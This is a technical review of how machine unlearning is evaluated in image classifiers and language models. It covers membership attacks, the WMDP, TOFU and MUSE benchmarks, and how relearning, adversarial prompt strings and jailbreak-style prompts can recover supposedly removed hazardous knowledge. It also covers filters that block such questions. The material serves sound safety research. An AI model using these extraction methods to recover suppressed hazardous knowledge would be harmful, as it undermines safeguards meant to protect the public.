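$$\text{Final score} = \mathcal{F} \times \frac{\text{retain accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{retain accuracy, retrained}} \times \frac{\text{test accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{test accuracy, retrained}}.$$

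If an unlearned model is 95% as accurate as the reference on the retain set and 90% as accurate on the test set, its forgetting score is multiplied by $0.95 \times 0.90$, or about 0.86.

Several leading entries beat existing methods such as SCRUB and NegGrad+ on this score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take as evidence of progress. They add that the entrants developed their methods to maximize this score, while the older methods may have been designed for other goals. The entry with the highest forgetting score reset 99% of the weights in most layers before fine-tuning, and the utility factors lowered its score the most. The averages also hide a few photos that were hard to forget. Their $\hat\varepsilon$ was near 6, about the highest value the setup could register, under all 12 methods the team analyzed.

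### What membership scores miss

U-LiRA uses a separate rule for each picture, but Hayes and colleagues still chose the pictures at random, and most pictures leave little trace in a model even before unlearning. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead built a forget set that mixed the pictures models memorize most with well-protected ones, and they designed their own attack, RULI. The table gives their results for SCRUB on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the percentage of forgotten pictures the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of unseen ones. Blind guessing would identify 1%.

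| Pictures tested | Attack | Accuracy | Identified at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from one class | U-LiRA | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| Random, from one class | RULI | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| Most memorized | U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| Most memorized | RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% |

The choice of pictures mattered much more than the choice of attack. The memorized pictures are the right ones to use when testing for privacy, because a promise to delete someone's data covers unusual photos as much as typical ones.

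Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA did little better than chance on random pictures from one class, which is hard to reconcile with the first row. Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of U-LiRA, and their classifiers were at least 88% accurate, compared with 73% on average in the earlier experiment. More accurate classifiers may memorize less, which could explain the difference. How much an average picture leaks seems to depend heavily on the setup, so neither figure should be taken as a general property of SCRUB.

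Naderloui and colleagues also argue that membership inference mixes up privacy, which is whether an outsider who has only the unlearned model can tell forgotten pictures from unseen ones, with what they call efficacy, which is whether the unlearned model treats a forgotten picture as a retrained model would. On memorized pictures, RULI was right only 54% of the time on the privacy question for ℓ1-sparse, but 81% of the time on the efficacy question. If unlearning changes a model's behavior on both forgotten and unseen pictures, the two remain hard to tell apart, even though the model behaves very differently from the retrained reference. On CIFAR-10, unlearning also reduced accuracy on memorized pictures that the model was supposed to retain. The retrained reference classified 96% of them correctly, while the unlearned models averaged 65%.

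A low membership score can itself be a sign of bad unlearning. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker the original model and two others, one unlearned and one retrained, and asked it to tell those two apart. Several unlearning methods try to minimize membership scores, and they often pushed the scores below the retrained model's, so the attacker could often identify the unlearned model by its lower score. Unlearned models also behaved more like the original on the forget set than retrained models did, which gave the attacker a second clue. With these clues, the attacker was right more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and always right when the forget set was a whole class.

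This is a very strict standard. Brimhall and colleagues prove that if training is random, no deterministic unlearning procedure can meet it. The attacker has the original model and knows the procedure, so they can run it themselves and check which of the two models matches the result exactly. This would work even if the procedure had removed every trace of the forget set. Failing the test therefore shows only that a model can be recognized as unlearned, not that it still contains the deleted information.

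### Wrong levels, similar rankings

The better tests take a lot of computation. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if checking an unlearning method takes much more computation than retraining, there is little reason to use the method. Tests that take less computation would still be very useful if they could at least identify the better of two methods, and some evidence suggests they can.

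In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the population attack badly overstated how much every method had forgotten, but it ranked the methods in a similar order to U-LiRA. Someone who only wants to know which method forgets more may therefore be able to use the population attack, which takes less compute.

Triantafillou and colleagues found something similar when they simplified their own evaluation. The full version estimates the forgetting score 20 times, each time with 1,024 newly trained original models and 1,024 new retrained ones, for more than 40,000 training runs in total. Training one set of each and reusing it for all 20 estimates gave similar scores and the same ranking. Choosing the attack's cutoffs on one group of models and testing them on another did too, although this raised all the scores somewhat. The main exception was the version that needed the least compute, which the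 competition had used. It starts every unlearning run from the same original model, and it underrated one of the leading entries, probably because that entry added no randomness of its own.

The versions that need less computation still test each photo separately against retrained models. Much simpler measures preserved the ranking less well. Triantafillou and colleagues also computed the accuracy gap, which is the difference in forget accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model. Methods with similar gaps often had very different forgetting scores. A simple membership attack ranked the leading entries differently from the full evaluation, but its results were too noisy to be sure that the order really differed. Naderloui and colleagues likewise found almost equal accuracy gaps for SCRUB (7.5 points) and for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning (7.75 points). Yet at a 1% false-alarm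 rate, RULI identified 9% of the memorized pictures after SCRUB and 23% after gradient ascent. Older rankings based on population attacks may thus be roughly right about which methods are better, even though those attacks make all the methods look more effective than they are. Forget accuracy alone is a less reliable guide both to which methods are better and to how well they work.

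## Do tests of language models overstate forgetting too?

Researchers who try to remove hazardous knowledge from a language model usually report its accuracy on questions about that knowledge, which should fall to about chance, and its accuracy on general questions, which should hold steady. Both are output-level tests, the kind that image classifiers passed too easily. Since 2024, several groups have found that small changes to these tests produce very different results. Most of the changes made unlearning look less successful, but some of the new tests have a flaw that can exaggerate how much knowledge is left.

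### Scores near chance

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Academics and consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Because a public list of questions about weapons could help an attacker, the questions cover closely related or preliminary material, and the designers dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive.

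The model sees a question with its options, and its answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. For general knowledge, the designers used MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions on many subjects. These are the first scores reported for RMU, from 2024, before and after unlearning:

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
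| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

These models are now far behind the best ones, but researchers still score unlearning this way. Łucki and colleagues later unlearned Zephyr-7B with RMU and got 29.9% on biosecurity. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports a method that scores lower than RMU on biosecurity and cybersecurity and slightly higher on MMLU. RMU was already within about six points of chance on the first two, so there is little room left for improvement on them.

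Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/4$. On that assumption, Zephyr-7B knew about 52% of the biosecurity answers before unlearning and 8% afterwards. With 1,273 questions, the standard error is only about 1.2 points, so 31.2% is low but still above chance. Someone who asks the model questions like these in the ordinary way will get little help. The result also extends somewhat beyond the published questions. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive, and models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

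A score near chance doesn't show that the model resembles one that never learned the material. A reference model retrained without that material would still know ordinary biology and could rule out some of the wrong options, so it might well score above the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody has trained such a model, so the right target is unknown. A model that scores 25% may have lost too much, like the classifier that labels every airplane as a bird. RMU also lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, although the model was supposed to keep that knowledge.

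*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) makes the same point about membership inference in fine-tuned language models, where exact retraining is practical. It concludes that a score near chance is not evidence of forgetting without a reference model to establish what score chance would produce. No approximate method it tested could simultaneously remove the membership signal, change the targeted behavior and keep the model useful.

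A model can also score low while its weights, and all the knowledge in them, are unchanged. In *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions to recognize the hazardous ones, then used it as a filter for a model that had not been through unlearning. On the other half, the filtered model scored 31.7% on biosecurity, almost the same as the 31.2% of a model unlearned with RMU. The filter did less well on cybersecurity, where the filtered model scored 39.8% and the RMU model 28.2%, but it preserved performance on general virology much better.

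Li and colleagues had warned that using only WMDP could give "a false sense of model safety", but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP. In their survey of 72 unlearning papers from 2024, 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

### What TOFU and MUSE add

Unlike WMDP, TOFU has a retrained reference model. Its main score, forget quality, measures how closely the unlearned model's behavior on forget-set questions matches the reference's. The comparison uses the truth ratio, which is the likelihood of wrong answers relative to that of the right one. A model can therefore score poorly by forgetting too much as well as too little.

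Failure on TOFU is a bad sign for an unlearning method, but success is weak evidence that the method would work on a whole field of hazardous knowledge. As with the items in the PaLM 2 experiment, the model had memorized TOFU's facts only shortly before. It also can't work out an invented birthplace from other things it knows, whereas it may be able to work out some hazardous biology from ordinary biology.

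MUSE, which Shi, Lee and colleagues released in 2024, uses news articles and books to test unlearning against six criteria. The unlearned model should not reproduce the deleted text word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal through membership inference that the text was in the training data. It should also stay useful on the remaining material, and the method should cope with larger forget sets and repeated requests. Testing wording and content separately is useful for hazardous knowledge, because someone planning an attack needs the facts, not the exact sentences. But the facts in MUSE still come from a known list of texts, so a good score is little evidence that a method can remove knowledge for which no such list exists.

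MUSE is more realistic than TOFU in that its forget and retain texts share words and names. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports that its method did slightly worse on MUSE for this reason, and hazardous and harmless biology overlap far more. But neither benchmark normally tests whether someone could recover the information with adversarial prompts. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's privacy score both use ordinary questions.

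### Questions too close to the forget text

An early audit examined a model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. They had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic words replaced the books' names and terms. When they gave the model passages to continue, GPT-4 graded how much familiarity with the books each continuation showed. The score was 77% lower than the original model's.

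Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, applied eight further tests. They suspected that the familiarity score favored the method, because a model can score highly only by using terms from the books, and the method had trained it to avoid those terms. So they asked trivia questions instead. The unlearned model could still answer questions about the books, although it no longer wrote as if it knew them. It scored about the same as the original model on questions with two options and slightly better on short-answer questions.

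The other tests gave a more mixed picture:

- The familiarity score remained lower than the original model's when the prompts were in Spanish or Russian, although the original also did poorly in those languages.
- Prompts designed to get around safety training raised the score modestly, as did giving the model a summary or the opening lines of the first book.
- Linear probes found the right answers to easy questions as accurately in the unlearned model as in the original.
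- Familiarity with related subjects, such as English mythology and the production of the films, fell as well.

Unlearning had therefore affected more than the exact training text, but much less than 77% suggests. Eldan and Russinovich had cautioned that their evaluation might miss adversarial or unusual ways to extract information. That caution reasonably accounts for the results from the special prompts, but trivia questions are about the most ordinary way to find out what someone knows about a book.

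WMDP has a similar problem. Its biology forget set includes the papers that the experts used to write the questions, so a method could suppress what is in those papers and leave similar knowledge that the model learned elsewhere. The designers' main precaution was to keep the questions themselves out of the unlearning data. The 122 withheld questions also help, but they were written in the same way and may draw on the same papers. They are a better test of whether forgetting extends to more sensitive questions than of whether it extends to topics missing from the forget set.

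The precaution also works only if researchers follow it. ECO, a method that detects forget-set questions and corrupts the model's input, originally trained its WMDP detector on benchmark questions. Thaker and colleagues found that the detector had learned to rely on a line naming the subject, which the testing software puts before each question. Names of general subjects often contained the word "college", while names of WMDP subjects never did. Without that line, the detector was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

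TOFU is also easy to beat with a superficial trick, because nearly every question or answer contains the author's full name. When Thaker and colleagues replaced any output that mentioned a forgotten author with a refusal, they blocked at least 99.7% of forget-set answers and no others. This would not satisfy TOFU's standard, since the retrained reference model doesn't refuse, but it shows how easily the two sets of questions can be separated by name.

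In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Doshi and Stickland tested RMU and an earlier method, LLMU, and raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750% with simple changes to the prompt. An increase of 1,750% multiplies a score by 18.5, and accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the score must have started below about 5.4%. Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%. The largest increases therefore came from models that had almost stopped giving valid or correct answers, not from models that were guessing.

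### Forget and retain questions never mixed

Real questions often involve both forgotten and retained material, but most benchmarks test the two in separate questions. A method can then do well by detecting which kind each question is and treating the whole question accordingly.

Thaker and colleagues tested this on TOFU by joining pairs of its questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. The retrained reference invents an answer to the first and gets the second right. One of TOFU's own baselines, which trains the model to prefer an "I don't know" reply, tended to refuse both. ECO also refused many of the pairs, and in at least one case it correctly answered both questions, including the one about the forgotten author. Both methods had kept their accuracy on retained authors when the questions came one at a time, but lost much of it on the pairs. Gradient ascent,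 which had looked worse on single questions, hardly changed on the pairs.

They made an even smaller change to MMLU for models unlearned on WMDP. In each question, they replaced one wrong option with the name of a virus that appears often in the forget text. The correct option remained, and the change should have made the question easier, if anything. The original Zephyr-7B generally improved. The version unlearned with RMU lost about 28 points in overall accuracy, falling to near chance, and almost 30 points in college biology. A version of RMU with additional training against attacks did worse than chance in every category they tested.

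This fault makes tests overstate how much a model retains more than how much it forgets, but it is also evidence of how unlearning works. If a single word can spoil the answer to a harmless question, the effect of unlearning probably depends on words associated with the topic. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes research that reached this conclusion and compared such words to backdoor triggers. Suppression that depends on a trigger might fail when someone asks about the same topic in other words.

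The designers have replied only in part. Maini and colleagues said that TOFU does not cover every scenario. Li and colleagues released the biology and security texts they had left out of RMU's retain set, so that later methods could learn to keep more. Using those texts would still leave the test questions separate. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) goes further by supplementing the usual scores with questions on the boundary of the forgotten topic. It also counts the highest accuracy achieved by any of several extraction methods, rather than accuracy on plain questions alone.

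### Tests that teach the answer

Stronger tests try to recover the knowledge, either by training the unlearned model a little more or by searching for text to put before a question so that the model answers it. If accuracy rises, researchers usually conclude that the model still had the knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that the test itself may have taught the model that knowledge.

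Their clearest evidence comes from Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained the model on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. The questions must contain patterns that help a model pick the right option without knowing the fact. A relearning test on TOFU can therefore raise forget-set accuracy even in a model that retains none of the knowledge being tested.

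For the search-based test, they calculate that a string of 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can carry $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits, while the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions take $0.55 \times 1{,}300 \times 2 = 1{,}430$ bits. The string could therefore in principle encode every answer that the model gets right. But this is only an upper limit. In the attack they criticize, Łucki and colleagues fitted the string to fewer than ten questions, so it could pick up the other answers only from a model that already contained them. The procedure uses the original model, so a leak is possible, but the calculation doesn't show that one occurred.

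Feng and colleagues then showed that a string can raise scores on a model that has not undergone unlearning. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biosecurity questions until it had memorized them, then used this copy and seven of the questions to find a string. When they put the string before the questions, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpreted this as the prompt supplying information. The string might instead have helped the model use biology it already knew. Repeating the experiment on a model with no knowledge of biology would help distinguish these explanations.

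The form of the answer mattered even more. With a string of this kind, the unlearned model scored 53.9% on the biosecurity questions when it only had to pick a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Unlearning seems to have failed by the first measure but mostly held by the second. The second is closer to the actual risk because someone seeking help with a weapon needs written answers, although a failure to write an answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

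Three of the study's authors, Feng, Schwarzschild and Kolter, also designed TOFU, so they are partly criticizing their own benchmark. They recommend that researchers limit and report how much information a test adds, and that they test in several answer formats. A more direct remedy is to run the same test on a retrained reference model and count only the difference, which is possible on TOFU and MUSE but not on WMDP. Li and colleagues defend WMDP on different grounds. They assume that a company controls access to the model and can unlearn after any fine-tuning by users, so further training is outside the threat they meant to address. Once the weights are public, however, further training is part of the threat, and facts often return after a brief amount of it.

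### Testing the tests

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 forgetting scores on models they had trained with or without certain facts. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B with the facts about 10% of TOFU's fictional authors and 30 without, varying the wording and format. A score is faithful if it separates the two groups. They measured this as the chance that a random model with the facts scores higher than a random one without. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

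They also used about 400 unlearned models to test whether a low score lasts. In one test, they rounded the weights to four bits, a common way to save memory that adds no information. In the other, they trained the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the forget set again and compared how far each one's score rose:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the retrained reference}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model}},\; 1\right).$$

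If the reference gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, then $R$ is 0.5, and the extra gain suggests that the unlearned model kept knowledge the score had missed. Both models receive the same training, so comparing their gains largely cancels out what they learn during the test.

| Score | What it measures | Faithful | Lasts after rounding | Lasts after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | how little of an answer the model needs to complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
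| Truth ratio | likelihood of wrong answers against the right one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Answer probability | likelihood of the right answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (loss) | whether the loss is unusually low | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength did best overall. The membership tests were good at telling whether a model had ever learned the facts, but their results on unlearned models often changed after rounding alone. No score held up well in every column. The 12 scores also don't include accuracy on multiple-choice questions, the most common measure of hazardous knowledge.

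*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) instead looked inside the models, measuring the information about the forget set that the original and unlearned models still shared. It found a significant amount even where standard scores indicated success. Unlearned models that retained more of this information were more vulnerable to attack.

### Different tests, different winners

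For image classifiers, a weak membership attack badly overstated forgetting but ranked the methods much as a strong one did. The evidence for language models is less reassuring. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning runs for each, and combined their scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. In the table, a higher forgetting score means that less of the material is detectable, and the privacy score is highest for models that membership tests can't distinguish from the reference. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any of the three scores is low. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original.

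| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

Gradient difference ranks first of the eight methods on forgetting alone but last in the combined ranking, because it forgot far more than the reference and so became easy to recognize. SimNPO rises from sixth to first. The combined order depends heavily on the privacy column, which consists of the same membership tests that rounding often overturned. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores give very different rankings.

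The comparison between RMU and NPO is just as unstable on WMDP. Feng and colleagues measured the shortest added text that would make a model give the right answer. On four-option multiple-choice questions, models unlearned with either method needed only slightly longer text than the original model. When the model had to write the answer, RMU increased the length needed on biosecurity and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to reduce it below the original model's. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also found that the better method depended on which stronger test was used. Methods like NPO generally held up better against retraining on the forgotten topic, and methods like RMU held up better against fine-tuning on other topics.

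The contrast with images arises partly because the tests changed in different ways. The weak and strong attacks on classifiers, and on PaLM 2, were both used to detect whether an item had been in the training data, and the strong attacks were more accurate. Most of the newer language-model tests measure something else, such as written answers instead of multiple-choice letters, or resistance to retraining instead of the current score. When image researchers also changed what they measured, for example from the accuracy gap to a per-picture forgetting score, methods that had looked equal got different results.

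## Which simple baselines were hard to beat, and does that hold for language models?

A paper that proposes an unlearning method usually compares it with a few older ones, and the new method can score better simply because nobody tuned the others. When image researchers did tune the older methods, further training on the retain set was among the best, though it is one of the simplest. For language models, the simple baseline that has been hardest to beat is a filter that leaves the weights unchanged.

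### Eighteen methods with the same tuning budget

Cadet and colleagues noticed that earlier papers tended to run competing methods with default settings, and often compared a new method only with fine-tuning, gradient ascent and random relabeling. They tested these three alongside eight methods from the literature and seven high-ranking entries from the NeurIPS competition. Their five datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and faces labeled by age. They trained a ResNet-18 on all five and a small vision transformer, TinyViT, on all but the faces, which makes nine settings. In each setting, the forget set was a random 10% of the training pictures, and they repeated everything from ten random initializations.

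Every method got the same tuning budget of 300 trials per setting. A trial is one choice of learning rate, number of passes and so on. They looked for the trial with the lowest value of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(|\Delta_r| + |\Delta_f| + |\Delta_v|\right) + |2m - 1|,$$

where $\Delta_r$, $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_v$ are the differences in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the retain set, the forget set and held-out pictures, and $m$ is the accuracy of a simple membership attack. The last term is zero when the attacker is guessing. Tuning in this way requires a retrained reference, which a developer who wants to avoid retraining would not have.

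To score the tuned methods, they added up the relative errors in accuracy. With $a_r$, $a_f$ and $a_t$ for the unlearned model's accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and stars for the reference's, the retention deviation is

$$\left|\frac{a_r}{a_r^*} - 1\right| + \left|\frac{a_f}{a_f^*} - 1\right| + \left|\frac{a_t}{a_t^*} - 1\right|.$$

A clustering algorithm then sorted the methods in each setting into a best, a middle and a worst group. On retention deviation, fine-tuning was in the best group in eight of the nine settings. Gradient ascent was never in the best group and was in the worst group seven times. In one setting it failed to produce ten usable models. NegGrad+, which adds a retain loss to gradient ascent, was in the best group five times and in the middle group four times. Beating only gradient ascent therefore shows very little about a method, and Cadet and colleagues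 recommend using NegGrad+ in comparisons instead.

Fine-tuning did less well against the membership attack, where it was in the best group in six settings. The attack also has a weakness, which is that it mislabels some pictures consistently. On CIFAR-100, it labeled the same 10% of the forget set as training data in all ten retrained ResNet-18 models, though none of them had been trained on those pictures. With random guessing, about one picture in a thousand would be labeled as training data all ten times.

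### How a model with 38% test accuracy came first

CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 gives the clearest view of the differences, because the original model is far more accurate on pictures it trained on than on new ones. These are some of the results, averaged over the ten initializations:

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Retention deviation | Membership attack | Speed relative to retraining |
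|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% | 0.85 | 73% | – |
| Retrained reference | 100% | 55% | 55% | 0 | 49% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 55% | 54% | 0.05 | 50% | 5× |
| Random relabeling | 100% | 55% | 52% | 0.06 | 49% | 4× |
| SCRUB | 97% | 50% | 53% | 0.15 | 51% | 4× |
| NegGrad+ | 89% | 59% | 49% | 0.29 | 49% | 12× |
| Masked Small Gradients | 91% | 38% | 38% | 0.71 | 50% | 4× |
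| Gradient ascent | 34% | 33% | 24% | 1.61 | 55% | 40× |

Fine-tuning almost reproduces the reference in about a fifth of the time. Masked Small Gradients, the competition's runner-up, combines the gradients from the retain and forget sets, resets the weights whose combined gradient is smallest, and trains on the retain set again. It loses 17 points of test accuracy, and its deviation here is $0.09 + 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.71$, yet Cadet and colleagues rank it first overall.

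The ranking counts how often each method landed in the best group. In this setting, gradient ascent did so badly that it formed the worst group by itself, which left Masked Small Gradients in the middle group with methods whose deviation was around 0.3. Masked Small Gradients therefore lost only one placement and tied with fine-tuning, at eight of nine settings. Against the membership attack, it was in the best group in all nine.

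Plain averages favor fine-tuning. Over the nine settings, its deviation averages 0.05 and never exceeds 0.15, while that of Masked Small Gradients averages 0.13, mostly because of this one failure. Cadet and colleagues also counted how often each method was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method did better on accuracy and membership together. Fine-tuning was on it three times and Masked Small Gradients never. The best evidence for Masked Small Gradients comes from a harder test, U-LiRA, an attack that uses a separate rule for each picture. On CIFAR-10, the method held up well against it, as did Convolution Transpose, which transposes the weights of the convolutional layers and retrains on the retain set.

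Counting placements also gives equal weight to settings where there is hardly anything to forget. On MNIST, the original model, with no unlearning, has a deviation of 0.01, and the membership attack on it is right 51% of the time. The original model is a strong baseline even on CIFAR-10. With TinyViT, its deviation is 0.15, compared with 0.17 for Convolution Transpose, although Convolution Transpose did reduce the attack's accuracy from 53% to 50%.

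### Why fine-tuning does well on random pictures

As with the 500 airplanes, the retrained reference is about as accurate on a random forget set as on any other unseen pictures. In the table above, its forget accuracy and test accuracy are both 55%. Unlearning therefore only has to remove what the model memorized about particular pictures.

Researchers measure the memorization of a single picture $x$ with label $y$ by the difference that including it makes:

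$$\Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained with } x] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained without } x].$$

The difference between the original model's forget accuracy and the reference model's is a rough estimate of how much there is to unlearn on average. It is 43 points on CIFAR-100 and no more than about one point on MNIST. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) estimated which training images and texts barely influence a model, and dropped them from the forget set before running leading methods from the competition. Privacy and accuracy stayed comparable, so much of a random forget set needs no unlearning. Dropping such examples from the retain set too cut unlearning time by up to about half.

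This can't be the whole explanation on CIFAR-100, where there was plenty to forget. Fine-tuning probably works there because the remaining images don't support the label the model memorized for an unusual image, so the model loses that label once the tuned learning rate is high enough to change the weights. Fine-tuning also has to change the right weights. When Cadet and colleagues trained only the last layers, accuracy on the forget set stayed at 83%.

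The advantage disappears and fine-tuning fails when the forget set is a whole class, on which the reference scores zero, or a set of atypical pictures. Cadet and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to whole classes or particularly difficult data, and that they tested only a single deletion of a fixed size. Hazardous knowledge is more like a whole class than a random sample, because the developer wants the model to lose an ability rather than the traces of a few examples.

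### Fine-tuning a language model on what it should keep

In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) included plain fine-tuning among their baselines. They trained OLMo-7B, an open language model, on either BBC News articles or the first Harry Potter book, then tried to make it unlearn that text. They used the model from before this training as the reference. They measured the average similarity gap, which is the difference between how closely the unlearned model's output and the reference model's output resemble the original passages. They also measured utility, the average score on general tasks.

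| Model | Gap, news | Utility, news | Gap, book | Utility, book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.2 | 53.3 | 74.7 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 48.5 | 53.2 | 7.9 | 50.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.3 | 41.2 | 2.5 | 50.6 |
| KL minimization | 6.5 | 48.9 | 1.0 | 47.4 |

Fine-tuning removed about nine tenths of the gap for the book but only a third of it for the news articles, with almost no damage in either case. On the news articles, gradient difference made the model forget more but nearly destroyed its ability to write, leaving it repeating the same few tokens. Fine-tuning did respectably for such a simple method, but it came nowhere near its near-perfect match on CIFAR-100, and the text it was tested on was text the model had only just learned.

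Fine-tuning on the retain set will probably work less well for removing hazardous knowledge from language models. On CIFAR-100, it used the whole retain set and a fifth of the computation of full training. A fifth of the computation used to train a large language model would be very expensive, and unlearning runs use a tiny fraction of that. General text also doesn't train the model to forget virology, and a broad retain set may even help preserve that knowledge because it contains ordinary biology.

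### Prompts and filters

For language models, the simple baselines that were hard for weight-changing methods to beat came from outside work on classifiers. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested prompting and filtering, which both leave the model unchanged. Prompting adds an instruction to each question, for instance to answer as if the model had never heard of Harry Potter. Filtering uses a second step, often another language model, to check whether a question or answer concerns the forbidden topic, and blocks or corrupts it if so.

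Prompting gave inconsistent results. It halved Llama-2-7B's Harry Potter familiarity score, but also reduced the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 58% to 19%. It reduced familiarity more effectively in larger models. On TOFU, prompting did not change the answers, but filtering worked well with GPT-4 as the filter. The system refused between 92% and 98% of questions about forgotten authors and still answered more than 99% of the others correctly. Filtering needs a capable model, because when Llama-2-7B was the filter and the forget set was 5% of the authors, the system answered only 10% of the retained questions correctly.

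For WMDP, they had Llama-2-7B judge whether each question about biology or computing would suit an ordinary college exam. If not, they instructed the main model to answer wrongly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Zephyr-7B for this method, RMU, and SSD, which was developed for image classifiers and shrinks the weights most important to the forget set.

| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Virology (MMLU) |
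|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 38.0 |
| Prompting | 48.7 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Filtering | 47.5 | 37.4 | 56.6 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 |

The filter matched SSD on the hazardous questions and scored 16 points higher on general knowledge. RMU removed far more hazardous knowledge than either, so the crude filter did not beat the best weight-changing method of the time. The filter's biosecurity score is what we would expect if it flagged about 42% of the questions and the main model guessed on those.

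That estimate fits a later measurement. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, May 2026) tested a filter of this type with newer models. With Qwen3-14B, the filter refused 47% of biosecurity questions and 28% of ordinary MMLU questions. With Llama-3-8B, it refused 40% and 15%. *ICCU*'s own filter groups the forget set into clusters of similar items and has a language model write a refusal rule for each cluster. If a question is close enough to the clusters, a language model checks it against the nearest rules. With Qwen3-14B, this filter refused 96% of biosecurity questions and 3% of MMLU questions.

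| Qwen3-14B | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6% | 57.9% | 74.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.5% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| NPO | 26.3% | 27.1% | 25.1% |
| RMU | 46.1% | 42.5% | 59.9% |
| Pan and Wang's filter | 27.1% | 26.5% | 73.1% |

The filter's 27.1% is almost entirely a result of how refusals are scored. If a refusal counts as a guess, the expected score is $0.96 \times 25\% + 0.04 \times 79.6\% \approx 27.2\%$.

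The questions may also have been easy to recognize. Pan and Wang derived their rules from forget sets of 1,273, 1,987 and 408 items, exactly the numbers of questions in the three parts of WMDP. The filter was apparently built using the test questions, which WMDP's designers had taken care to avoid with RMU. Even without the rules, the distance check on Llama-3-8B refused at least 98% of the questions in each part, while mistakenly refusing 5% of MMLU questions. Adding the rules reduced those mistakes to 3%.

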